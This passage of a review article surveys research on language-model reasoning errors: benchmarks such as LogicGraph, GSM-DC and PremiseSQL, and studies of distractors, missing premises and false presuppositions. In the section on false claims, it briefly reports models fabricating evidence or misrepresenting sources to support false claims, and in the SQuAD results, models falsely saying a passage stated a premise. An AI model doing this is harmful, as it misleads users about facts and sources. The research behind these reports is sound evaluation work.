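| P6, P7 | 0 | 0.50 |

Scores would have risen between the two years even if the systems had not improved. The new rule penalizes a harmless extra citation less, but it also gives a score of 0.83 to an argument that doesn't work. A valid proof by an unlisted route still loses half its score. Premises remained a weak point for at least one strong entrant, since Tran and colleagues found more wrong citations than wrong answers in their own system's logs.

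### LogicGraph

LogicGraph, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt so far to score proofs when several are correct. A program builds each problem backward from its conclusion, choosing one of seven basic argument forms and creating premises that would prove the conclusion by that form. For example, to prove q it might create "if p then q" and p. It then does the same for some of the new premises until the proof is deep enough. To add another proof, it picks an intermediate conclusion and builds a different argument for it. It gives new premises fresh symbols so that they don't accidentally combine into unrecorded proofs.

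DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then turns the symbols into a story, and Prover9 checks that every step follows from its premises and that the goal can be derived. The final set has 900 problems with an average depth of about six steps. A third have two to four proofs, a third five to seven, and a third eight or more.

In one benchmark problem, 17 rules and three facts support four proofs that a research team completes a study on drought-resistant wheat. One proof uses the team's sensors and the season of its fieldwork. Another uses its ethics guidelines and what it publishes. These two proofs each need four of the given statements and share none, so, as in the visitor-pass problem, a grader that had only one of them as its gold set would give the other zero.

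#### Checking proofs without a gold list

The prompt asks a model to cite the facts, rules or earlier steps used at each step of its proofs. A second language model separates the proofs and translates each step into Prover9's notation. Prover9 then makes two checks:

- *Local validity*: does each step follow from the premises it cites?
- *Global validity*: does the final conclusion follow from the given premises used anywhere in the proof?

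A proof can be globally valid but locally invalid, or the reverse. Suppose a trace about Ada infers from P1 alone that she holds a key card, then cites P2 and P3 together in the next step. The proof is globally valid because all three necessary premises appear somewhere, but its first step is locally invalid. A proof that stops before it reaches the goal is globally invalid, even if every step is locally valid.

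The translator may use only given statements and earlier conclusions as premises, so a step that depends on an invented fact should fail. LogicGraph gives no rate for redundant premises. These pass Prover9's checks, and they may already have been dropped in translation, because the translator is told to include only the premises a step needs.

Wu and colleagues tested the method by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, the method agreed with the annotators on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Language models judging without Prover9 agreed on 77% to 87% of steps and 71% to 84% of proofs, even though they had reference proofs to consult. The annotators were four graduate students trained in logic who also co-authored the paper, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the gap between the method and the model judges is large,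 and I doubt that bias among the annotators explains it.

#### Results

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Offered proofs that were valid | Known proofs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 29.6% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 91.2% | 76.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 36.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7% | 47.8% | 15.7% |
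| o3 | 58.3% | 50.8% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 52.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0% | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% | 73.4% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 90.1% | 59.6% |

The middle column of figures comes closest to an error rate. About nine in ten of GPT-5.1's proofs failed, compared with about one in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's. Wu and colleagues class GPT-5.1 as a general-purpose model in this test, so its result should not be read as typical of models that reason at length before answering. In the "thinking" rows, Qwen3's share of valid proofs rises from 13.9% to 76.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rises only from 36.1% to 47.8%.

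These rates probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary questions. The prompt encourages a model to offer as many proofs as it can, and a model that has run out of good ones may offer bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is also close to the limit of what the method can measure, because the checker and the annotators disagreed on 4.8% of proofs, about half the rate at which the checker rejected Gemini 3 Pro's proofs.

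From the group of problems with the fewest proofs to the group with the most, Gemini 3 Pro's chance of finding at least one valid proof rose from 93.0% to 97.3%, but the share of the known proofs it found fell from 70.0% to 48.5%. As the number of steps increased, models found a valid proof less often, and a smaller share of the proofs they offered was valid.

#### Which errors are most common?

Wu and colleagues report that most models made relatively few comprehension errors, the group that includes invented facts. Errors in drawing conclusions were much more frequent, particularly invalid deductions and insufficient premises.

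Some of this difference comes from how the errors were labeled. A language model classified each failed step, and its instructions required a label for faulty reasoning but made one for faulty comprehension optional. Every failed step therefore counts as a reasoning error, whatever caused it. The comparison among kinds of reasoning error is more informative, but the tests of agreement with annotators covered only whether steps and proofs were valid, so the accuracy of the error-type labels is unknown.

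A failed proof of the wheat conclusion by Qwen3-235B-A22B is a clear case of an insufficient premise. The first step, that the team completes fieldwork in spring or in summer, is correct. The second step cites the rule that summer fieldwork leads to completing the study, and concludes that the team completes the study. The proof omits the spring case, although a rule and a fact in the context together cover it, so that rule and fact count as skipped premises here. The proof cites two of the four statements in the gold proof and nothing else, which would give it a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3.

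Wu and colleagues also describe "result-oriented" fabrication, in which a model that lacks a valid route to the target tends to invent an intermediate lemma (a statement proved on the way to the conclusion) or make an unjustified leap. Every LogicGraph problem has at least two valid proofs, so the model either has not found one or is generating another to add to its list.

Given this finding, the low rate of invented facts doesn't mean that models rarely make things up, because they may do so in the middle of a proof. Suppose a trace contains the step "Ada is a lab member, so she knows the door code", and then uses the door code to get her into the store room. The code is still made up, but it now appears as the conclusion of a step. Under Creswell and Shanahan's definition, later steps may use it without disconnecting the trace, and the error counts as an invalid deduction.

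### Errors labeled by people

Earlier human labels come from a dataset called REVEAL. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected 1,002 answers from three language models that are now old: Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2. The questions covered general knowledge, sports and rough numerical estimates. Five annotators judged each answer, which had 3.4 steps on average, and labeled three things:

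- *Relevance*: 98.6% of steps helped to answer the question, so 1.4% were irrelevant.
- *Logic*: 87.5% of the steps that drew an inference were logically correct, so 12.5% were not. Steps that came after a logical error had no label of their own.
- *Support*: among steps that stated facts about the world, retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs fully supported 43.8% and had no bearing either way on 38.6%. The rest had partial support or contradicted the evidence.

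The 38.6% includes true statements as well as false ones, so it is not a rate of invented facts. The questions came without a context, so the models had to supply facts from memory. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 19 were false. The other 21 were true, but the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant or contained too little information to confirm them.

The 1.4% figure counts whole steps that don't help answer the question. It isn't a rate of redundant premises either, because a useful step can still cite a premise it doesn't need.

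REVEAL's figures also leave out the answers that were hardest for people to judge. When fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label, Jacovi and colleagues moved the whole answer to a separate collection, which holds 18% of the answers.

The labels available for newer models measure different things. *GRACE* (2026) labels errors at each step of reasoning from a given text. In one example, a trace from the small model Qwen2.5-7B has a traveler named Berto going to Canada after the text has ruled Canada out. In another, the passage says that "almost all" advances in genetic research raise an ethical dilemma, and the trace changes "almost all" to "every". This change is easy to miss, and the stronger claim is an invented fact if a later step uses it as a premise.

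*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers the more recent models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators looked for the first step containing a false statement about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. If a body starts from height R in the problem but from 2R in step 2, the first error is at step 2, even if a different mistake at step 7 determines the final answer.

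Under these rules, a missing derivation or a plausible but unsupported claim does not count as an error by itself. Those exclusions make sense in physics, where solvers routinely use known laws without proving them. They also mean that a trace with no labeled error may still contain skipped premises or invented facts. The models studied appear to be the newest with published labels of this kind, so rates for the three failures in models released in the second half of 2026 remain unknown.

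### Comparing error rates

REVEAL's 12.5% of incorrect logical steps and LogicGraph's 9.9% of invalid proofs for Gemini 3 Pro can't be compared directly to judge how much has changed, because the first figure is per step and the second is per proof. A proof fails if any of its steps does, so if each step has an independent 5% chance of failing, about 40% of ten-step proofs will contain a failure. The effect is smaller in REVEAL, where 12.5% of logical steps are incorrect and 18.5% of answers contain a logical error. LogicGraph's proofs are also longer, and a solver checks them.

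Even per-step error rates may not be comparable, because researchers divide traces into steps differently. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that most work starts a new step at every blank line, which can split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases. A trace with two errors in 20 short steps has an error rate of 10%, but merging those steps in pairs can raise the rate to 20%.

Abandoned attempts also distort the error rates of reasoning models. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tracked which steps contribute to the final answer. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, nearly 90% of the erroneous steps did not contribute (89.3% with a Gemini model as annotator, 89.7% with GPT-5.1). In the cases examined for a cause, the model had switched to another strategy (40%), checked and corrected the step (33%) or rejected an assumption behind it (10%).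 The error rate for a whole trace could therefore be many times higher than the rate for the steps that support the answer. The size of this gap varies. On the same problems, non-reasoning models left far fewer of their errors unused.

The gold proofs have errors too. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 39 human-written steps whose formal translations did not follow from the problem's premises. In 21 cases the person had reasoned badly, for example by omitting a required condition or introducing information that the premises did not support. Another 11 were mistakes in translating the step into logic, and 7 were mistakes in the dataset's own formal annotations. A model that reasons correctly may therefore lose marks for not reproducing an error in the gold proof. Solver-based checks like LogicGraph's can also reject a sound step if its translation is wrong.

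## What do models do when a problem contains irrelevant, missing or false premises?

Error counts don't show what causes an error, so researchers change one premise in a problem, keep the rest the same and compare the results. In Ada's case, they could add the bicycle, delete the rule about key cards, or insert a door code.

### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, 2023) added an irrelevant sentence just before the question in 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence, which compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, doesn't change the answer, 24.

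The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, has many versions of each problem, and Shi and colleagues tested about 40 per problem. When OpenAI's Codex model reasoned step by step, it solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems. Solving every version is a strict test, since a model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would solve all 40 versions of only about 13% of the problems.

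Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. Codex's accuracy was 63.1% with these sentences and 80.7% with sentences on other topics. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

A model given an irrelevant sentence may invent or skip a premise instead of adding a redundant one. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence is that her neighbor buys shampoo every 10 months. With one prompting method, Codex invented the premise that Maria buys soap every 10 months and answered $960. With another, it left the 10 out of its calculation but skipped the premise about how long the soap lasts, multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96.

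Later benchmarks varied the added material more systematically. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists several, including GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), which has a test that adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

### Up to fifteen distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* so that they could control the number of distractors. Each point in a graph is a quantity, and each connection shows that one quantity depends on another. One path leads to the answer, and everything off the path is a distractor. In their example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets there are. The distractors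 give figures for other shops, and some of these figures depend on quantities needed for the answer.

This benchmark, GSM-DC, can score the reasoning as well as the answer. *Path accuracy* requires a solution to include every quantity it needs and no others, so it penalizes both redundant and skipped premises. *Step accuracy* also requires all the arithmetic to be right.

On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 cut step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so grading only the answers would have missed some of the decline. The decline is more informative than the scores themselves, which are probably low even with one distractor because the format is unusually demanding. A single error fails the whole solution, and numbers wrap around after 4, so 4 × 4 counts as 1.

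Yang and colleagues also fit a curve in which the error rate is proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, so distractors seem to do more harm when the reasoning is longer. But these exponents are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. With δ = 0.49, going from 1 distractor to 15 should multiply the error rate by about 3.8, but the error rate rises only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

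### Reasoning models and distractors

Distractors also make reasoning models less accurate, though they affect standard models more. *DAGGER* (2026), which uses word problems in Bangla, reports that distractors lowered accuracy by up to 40.7 percentage points in standard models and by 14.2 to 19.9 points in reasoning models. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems had two distractors. Models may handle irrelevant details better in English, so the losses there may be smaller.

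English results come from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*. They added three kinds of material to 11 existing benchmarks: a random document, a random chat history, or a *hard negative*, which is text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are the scores on BBEH-Mini, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
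| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 55.3% | 50.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.0% | 43.6% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

As in the 2023 results, text closely related to the question does much more harm than unrelated text. Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, needs more caution because it describes a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses the harmonic mean of the 11 scores, which a single very low score can greatly lower. The ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 45%.

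Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran a more extreme test on newer models, putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question. Over four benchmarks, this changed average accuracy by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

Accuracy on individual questions was much less stable. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the padding and 20 times without, and subtracted the change expected from chance alone. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy on the most affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 points for GPT-5.5, while other questions became easier. The questions affected differed between models.

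Both models ran without a reasoning trace in that comparison. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable. With a high level of reasoning, it made few of the calculation errors that padding had caused, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

The result with made-up words is a useful baseline for the other experiments because these words are not premises and no trace could sensibly cite them. If gibberish can change an answer, then a changed answer after adding a sentence about Claire's father doesn't prove that the model used the sentence. GSM-DC is stronger evidence on this point because it measures which quantities the solution includes.

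### Removing a rule

Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, removed premises from logic puzzles, distinguishing redundant rules from essential ones. Their puzzles state, for example, that Anne is green or blue, and include a chain of rules by which green things are cold, cold things are rough, rough things are young and young things are nice. Each puzzle has four true-or-false questions. They trained three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B) on 80 puzzles and tested them on variants of 20 others.

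All three models scored 100% on the unaltered puzzles and on those missing a redundant rule. Without an essential rule, BERT scored 29.5% and the other two scored 25%. When the facts included an explicit contradiction, all three scored zero.

Bao and Fu describe the scores of 25% to 29.5% as near chance, but chance on true-or-false questions is 50%. A model would score 25% if it kept giving the original answers after the deletion had changed three of every four. The same behavior would explain a score of zero if the contradiction changed all of them. Bao and Fu say that the models act as if the missing rule were still there. That may be right, but the puzzles are so similar that a model could also have learned the usual answers and made little use of any of the rules. It would then have passed the redundant-rule test largely by repeating those answers.

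### Removing a number

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) test large models more fairly in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They define a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one answer until a premise was removed. In one of their tests, they deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the problems could no longer be solved. The right response is to point out the missing number or ask for it.

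| Model | Declined to answer or asked for the number | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |

Unlike the first two models, the other three are reasoning models, and all three wrote much more when a number was missing. Only o1 declined to answer more often than GPT-4o. The five models almost never declined to answer the complete problems, so their low rates of declining when a number was missing don't come from a general unwillingness to decline.

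In 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, at least one step questioned whether the problem was solvable, and the first such step was, on average, about the second. Yet only 16.5% of final responses declined to answer. Doubt is weak evidence that the model found the missing premise, because reasoning models also express doubt about complete problems. Still, a model that expresses doubt about whether a number exists and then answers anyway has usually had to assume one, which is an invented fact.

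Models respond very differently depending on how obvious the gap is. Fan and colleagues also paired stories with questions from other stories, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many pencils someone has. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 84.3% of these.

### A made-up price

A model may accept a missing premise when the question supplies it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, begins with a passage about the Normans that doesn't mention how many settlements they controlled. If the question asks for that number, a model answers that the passage does not give it. But if the question supposes 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants each and asks for the total population, the model computes 4,800.

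The main experiment uses GSM8K problems with questions that cannot be answered from the original text. Each question comes with one *unsupported* premise, meaning one that appears nowhere in the problem but is not necessarily false. Some premises are *actionable*, because they supply a number to compute with, and others are *inert*. Madiraju also varied whether the premise was about someone in the problem or a stranger, and tested 150 items in each of the four combinations.

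One problem asks for a total in dollars but gives no prices. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that nobody could determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the added premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the problem gave no price.

Madiraju counted a response as flagging the gap if it stated that the available information could not settle the question, and separately counted whether it gave an answer. These are the results for premises about someone in the problem:

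| Model | Flagged, inert premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, inert premise | Answered, usable premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

With a usable premise, every model flagged problems less often and answered more often, both for strangers and for people in the problem. All 16 differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

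But three of the four models still flagged the gap more often than not. For Gemma-4-26B, the two rates with a usable premise add up to 127.4%, so at least 27.4% of its responses both flagged the gap and gave an answer. In the Jones case, the model might reply that the problem gives no price, but that the total would be $42 at $3 each. That is arguably the best possible reply, but it counts partly as a failure in the experiment.

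The models are also small, with at most 26 billion parameters. A program scored the responses by searching for set phrases. Madiraju checked 40 responses by hand, found that the program missed many answers, and corrected it. The correction made the effect larger, but 40 responses are too few to show that the revised scoring is accurate in every condition.

A second experiment compares asking about a missing fact with asserting it. On GSM8K, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 86.7% of the gaps when the question asked about the fact and 48.7% when it asserted the fact. Its rate fell by a similar amount on questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% of the SQuAD items either way.

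These Qwen results count against the effect, at least for passages of this kind. The prediction is that the rates will fall, and a rate of 98% could fall a lot. Madiraju considers the results uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum, but that would be a good reason only if the prediction were a rise.

### Is accepting the price a mistake?

Madiraju also discusses the obvious objection that people use phrases like "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3" to introduce a supposition. In ordinary conversation, going along with a supposition is cooperative, and under this one $42 is the correct answer.

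The objection succeeds under the definitions used so far. The question is part of the problem, so the $3 price is in the context, and the trace that ends in $42 is connected and valid. The price is an invented fact only if the task restricts premises to the original text, and the models received no such instruction in the main experiment.

Some of Madiraju's other results are harder to excuse as models going along with a supposition. On the SQuAD items, models sometimes falsely wrote that the passage itself stated the premise.

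In another experiment, Madiraju changed or deleted one intermediate value in a worked solution and had Gemma-4-E2B finish the solution. The model reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time when a late value was deleted, but only 34.5% of the time when the same value was changed. It flagged the wrong value in 34% of the cases with a changed value. The prompt did not ask the model to suppose that the changed value was true, and the model could have found the error by comparing the value with the problem.

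Whether a model should accept a premise also depends on where the premise comes from. A person who asks a hypothetical question can set its terms, but a model has little justification for accepting a price just because it appears on a web page or in a faulty tool's output.

### Flawed database queries

In *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the models themselves supply many of the bad premises. The task is to turn a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Lin and colleagues altered 1,800 sound questions, or the accompanying database descriptions, so that each had one flaw. They tested 16 models on both the flawed and the original versions. The models could write a query or decline, and had to explain their choice.

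| What the prompt told the model | Flaws detected | Queries written for sound questions | Sound questions judged valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about flaws | 31.9% | 98.8% | – |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% | 32.1% |

When models were given no warning, newer ones did better, but their detection rates stayed below 50%. The rate rose from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 41.7% for GPT-6.1-Sol, and the highest was 49.2%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

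The prompt for the last row of the table includes the statement that the question contains a flaw. This is a false premise for the original questions, and a model could have found that out by checking the database description. About two thirds of the time, the models did not judge the original questions valid. Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the real flaws under this prompt but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, judging 70.4% of the original questions valid.

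A warning can also make a small model perform worse. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it became worse at rejecting contradictory ones.

#### How the failures happened

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 cases in which a model missed the flaw or misjudged it. They looked for four *failure mechanisms*, which are ways of making a flawed question appear answerable:

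- *Assumption injection* (72.6% of cases): the model adds an interpretation or value that nothing supports. For example, a question asks about the "person with id 5" in a database that doesn't settle who counts as a person, and the model silently decides that it means an actor.
- *Context or evidence misuse* (10.8%): the model treats partial evidence, such as an example value in the database, as conclusive.
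- *Contradiction reinterpretation* (1.4%): the model changes requirements that conflict until they fit together.
- *Explicit constraint omission* (0.9%): the model drops a requirement that the question states.

Assumption injection produces invented facts, and constraint omission resembles a skipped premise. Their percentages differ greatly, but they cover only mechanisms that two language-model judges both identified, and some cases fit none of the four mechanisms. The task also makes invention more likely, because many of the flaws are gaps that a model has to fill before it can write a query.

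Under the strongest warning, assumption injection fell from 81.0% to 31.1% of failures, while misuse of evidence rose from 1.5% to 58.1%. There were far fewer missed flaws under that warning, so the larger share doesn't mean that the warning caused many new misuses of evidence.

### False claims about the world

A model given a database description can check a premise against it, but often a model can rely only on what it learned in training. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote five questions about each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. One question is neutral, and the other four presuppose the claim with increasing force, ending with a demand for an article that supports it with evidence. A language-model judge then decided whether each response agreed with the claim.

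With reasoning switched on, models left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, averaged over the five kinds of question, and 37% to 70% for the most forceful kind. Reasoning helped, but not always by much. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on false claims from 68.6% to 73.7%. Qwen3-8B gained more, from 54.7% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%, so part of the gain may come from disagreeing more often in general.

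Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented it. In about 12%, it fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

The objection about suppositions partly applies here too, because a person can ask for a one-sided article without believing its claims. But such a request does not justify fabricating evidence. The objection also does not apply to the milder questions, where someone seems to want to know whether a claim is true.

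### Enough to compute with, or true?

Madiraju concludes that whether a model checks a premise depends substantially on whether it has something usable. The experiments support only part of a broader version of this idea, which is that models check whether they have enough information to compute an answer more than they check whether that information is true.

When a problem lacks information they need, models often make something up instead of stopping. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped when asked about pencils that no one had mentioned, but not when a GSM8K problem lacked a single number. It also declined only 6% of questions such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", which give no values. Even when warned that the question might contain errors, the models in PremiseSQL detected only 61.1% of missing constraints.

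Models don't generally ignore conflicts between premises either. Given the same warning, they detected 97.2% of the questions with contradictory conditions. This is some evidence against the broader idea, because a contradiction means that at least one premise is false, which is a problem with the truth of the premises rather than their number. The result isn't decisive, since a model can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements in the question, whereas a made-up price conflicts with nothing. The warning also told the models to look for errors, so the result doesn't show what they would do without it.

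Madiraju's test of models as judges also found no evidence that models scrutinize missing steps more than invented facts. The judges had to decide whether the answer followed in worked solutions that had either a step missing or an invented fact added. The three smaller models showed no clear difference between the two, while Gemma-4-26B rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact and 4.7% of those with a missing step. The missing steps may have been easy to infer, in which case accepting those solutions was reasonable.

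In the presupposition study, models agreed with false health claims more often as the wording of the questions became more insistent. This factor is unrelated to calculation, since the questions gave the models no numbers to calculate with.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a usable statement makes a model less likely to object that the original problem doesn't support an answer. To test the broader claim, Madiraju proposes telling models to rely only on the source and adding premises that the source contradicts. For example, the problem might give the price as $5 and the instructions might allow no other source, while the question still mentions $3. If a model then answered $42, it could not be because the model was accepting a reasonable supposition.

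## Why do models choose the wrong premises and invent facts?

Altering a problem shows when models make these errors, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which could operate together. Some explain redundant premises better than invented facts.

### Weak planning

A model can draw every inference correctly and still fail if it can't tell which inferences lead to the goal. In the puzzle about Fae the cat, for example, "Fae is a mammal" is valid but does not help. Saparov and He concluded from their PrOntoQA experiments that InstructGPT was good at individual inferences but poor at choosing which ones to make.

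More than nine in ten of InstructGPT's steps were valid on five-step problems with made-up words, but only 54.5% of its proofs were correct, even by the most permissive score, when the context listed the rules in the opposite order to the proof. Its first mistake was usually a misleading step, and the longer it then stayed off the correct path, the less likely it became to return. Smaller models' first mistake was more often an invalid or skipped step, so increasing model size seems to have improved inference more than planning.

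Bad luck in sampling does not explain the failures. Saparov and He generated 40 proofs for each of 100 problems and kept the one with the highest total probability, and 56% of the chosen proofs were correct. When they showed InstructGPT examples of a search that backs out of dead ends, 55% were correct. Neither result differs significantly from the 54.5% baseline.

In one of these problems, Polly is a yumpus, the context says each yumpus is angry, and the question is whether Polly is angry. One wrong proof skips that rule and continues to vumpuses, jompuses and rompuses. It then uses the invented premise that rompuses are not angry and answers "False". InstructGPT assigned this proof an average probability of about 97.8% per token, compared with 95.4% for a correct one. As in the earlier puzzle about Alex, a planning error came before the invented fact.

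Later models still fail this way, but on much harder problems. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models a list of rules, a starting fact and a goal, and asked only for the next step. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of rounds a search needs to establish which first step is right. In each round, the search follows every available branch from the starting fact one rule further.

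DeepSeek-R1 and o3 began to fail between lookaheads of 10 and 64. Their accuracy fell toward chance, which is one half with two branches and one quarter with four. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, failed at smaller lookaheads.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's traces on an equivalent task, in which the model must find a path through a network from a list of its connections. They chose problems with lookaheads of at least 300. Of 20 traces that wrongly reported no path, 15 left out a necessary connection partway through and 5 missed one of the branches at the start. The trace then usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. Of another 20 traces that gave an incorrect path, 16 invented a connection and 13 omitted one.

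Many of these errors look more like failures to find a statement in a long list than failures of planning. Even in networks with no branches, where there is only one possible next step and so nothing to plan, accuracy collapsed on long chains. Listing the connections in path order made every model nearly perfect. InstructGPT also did better on long PrOntoQA proofs when the rules came in proof order. Reordering the rules while keeping the same branches is therefore a good way to separate the two explanations, because it changes how hard a rule is to find without changing which step is right.

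*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports near-perfect scores for a few models on a test of formal proofs. Weaker models often wrote strategies too vague to guide a proof. Models also cited statements they had not yet established. One proof derives a contradiction from C and not-C, with an attached comment that C is "not directly available here". The comment is correct, so poor planning alone does not explain why the proof uses C anyway.

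### Surface cues

Weak planning does not predict which wrong premise a model will choose. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether superficial features of a sentence make models more likely to choose it. In the paper's main example, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The question is how many apples Judy has. The sentence about Judy's mother contains Judy's name but isn't needed to find the answer.

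Aoki and colleagues added one distractor to each GSM8K problem and counted how often the model's solution used it. The distractor either had no special feature, shared a person's name with the question, came first in the problem, or contained the word "not".

| Model | No special feature | Shared name | First position | Contains "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 18.4% | 57.9% | 19.7% | 17.1% |
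| Llama 2 13B | 43.2% | 69.7% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5% | 67.1% | 36.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 | 21.1% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 21.1% |

A shared name had by far the largest effect, but the effects of the cues varied with the model and the type of problem. On simpler computer-generated problems, GPT-3.5 used the distractor less often when the distractor shared a name (15% instead of 21%) but more often when it came first (49%).

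The next experiment tested when models rely on these cues. Each problem needed five steps, and each step had a distractor that mentioned the person from the previous step and had one of the cues. Aoki and colleagues gave the model the correct solution up to a given step and recorded whether it continued with the right premise or the distractor. Models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, and this trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues infer that models can track only a limited number of future steps and rely on cues when the answer is further away than that.

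This is a plausible way to combine the two explanations, but the experiment does not fully establish it. Every problem had five steps, so a model with fewer steps left had always seen more correct ones. The improvement could therefore come from having more of a correct solution to imitate. Problems of different lengths would separate these possibilities, since a model could then be four steps from the answer after one correct step or after six.

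Surface cues explain why models use redundant premises better than they explain why models invent facts. Every distractor in these experiments was in the context, so a model that chose one was selecting the wrong premise, not inventing a fact. To separate errors caused by surface cues from those caused by weak planning, researchers could give every person an equally uninformative name. This should remove the errors caused by names and leave those caused by limited planning.

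### Knowledge that replaces the context

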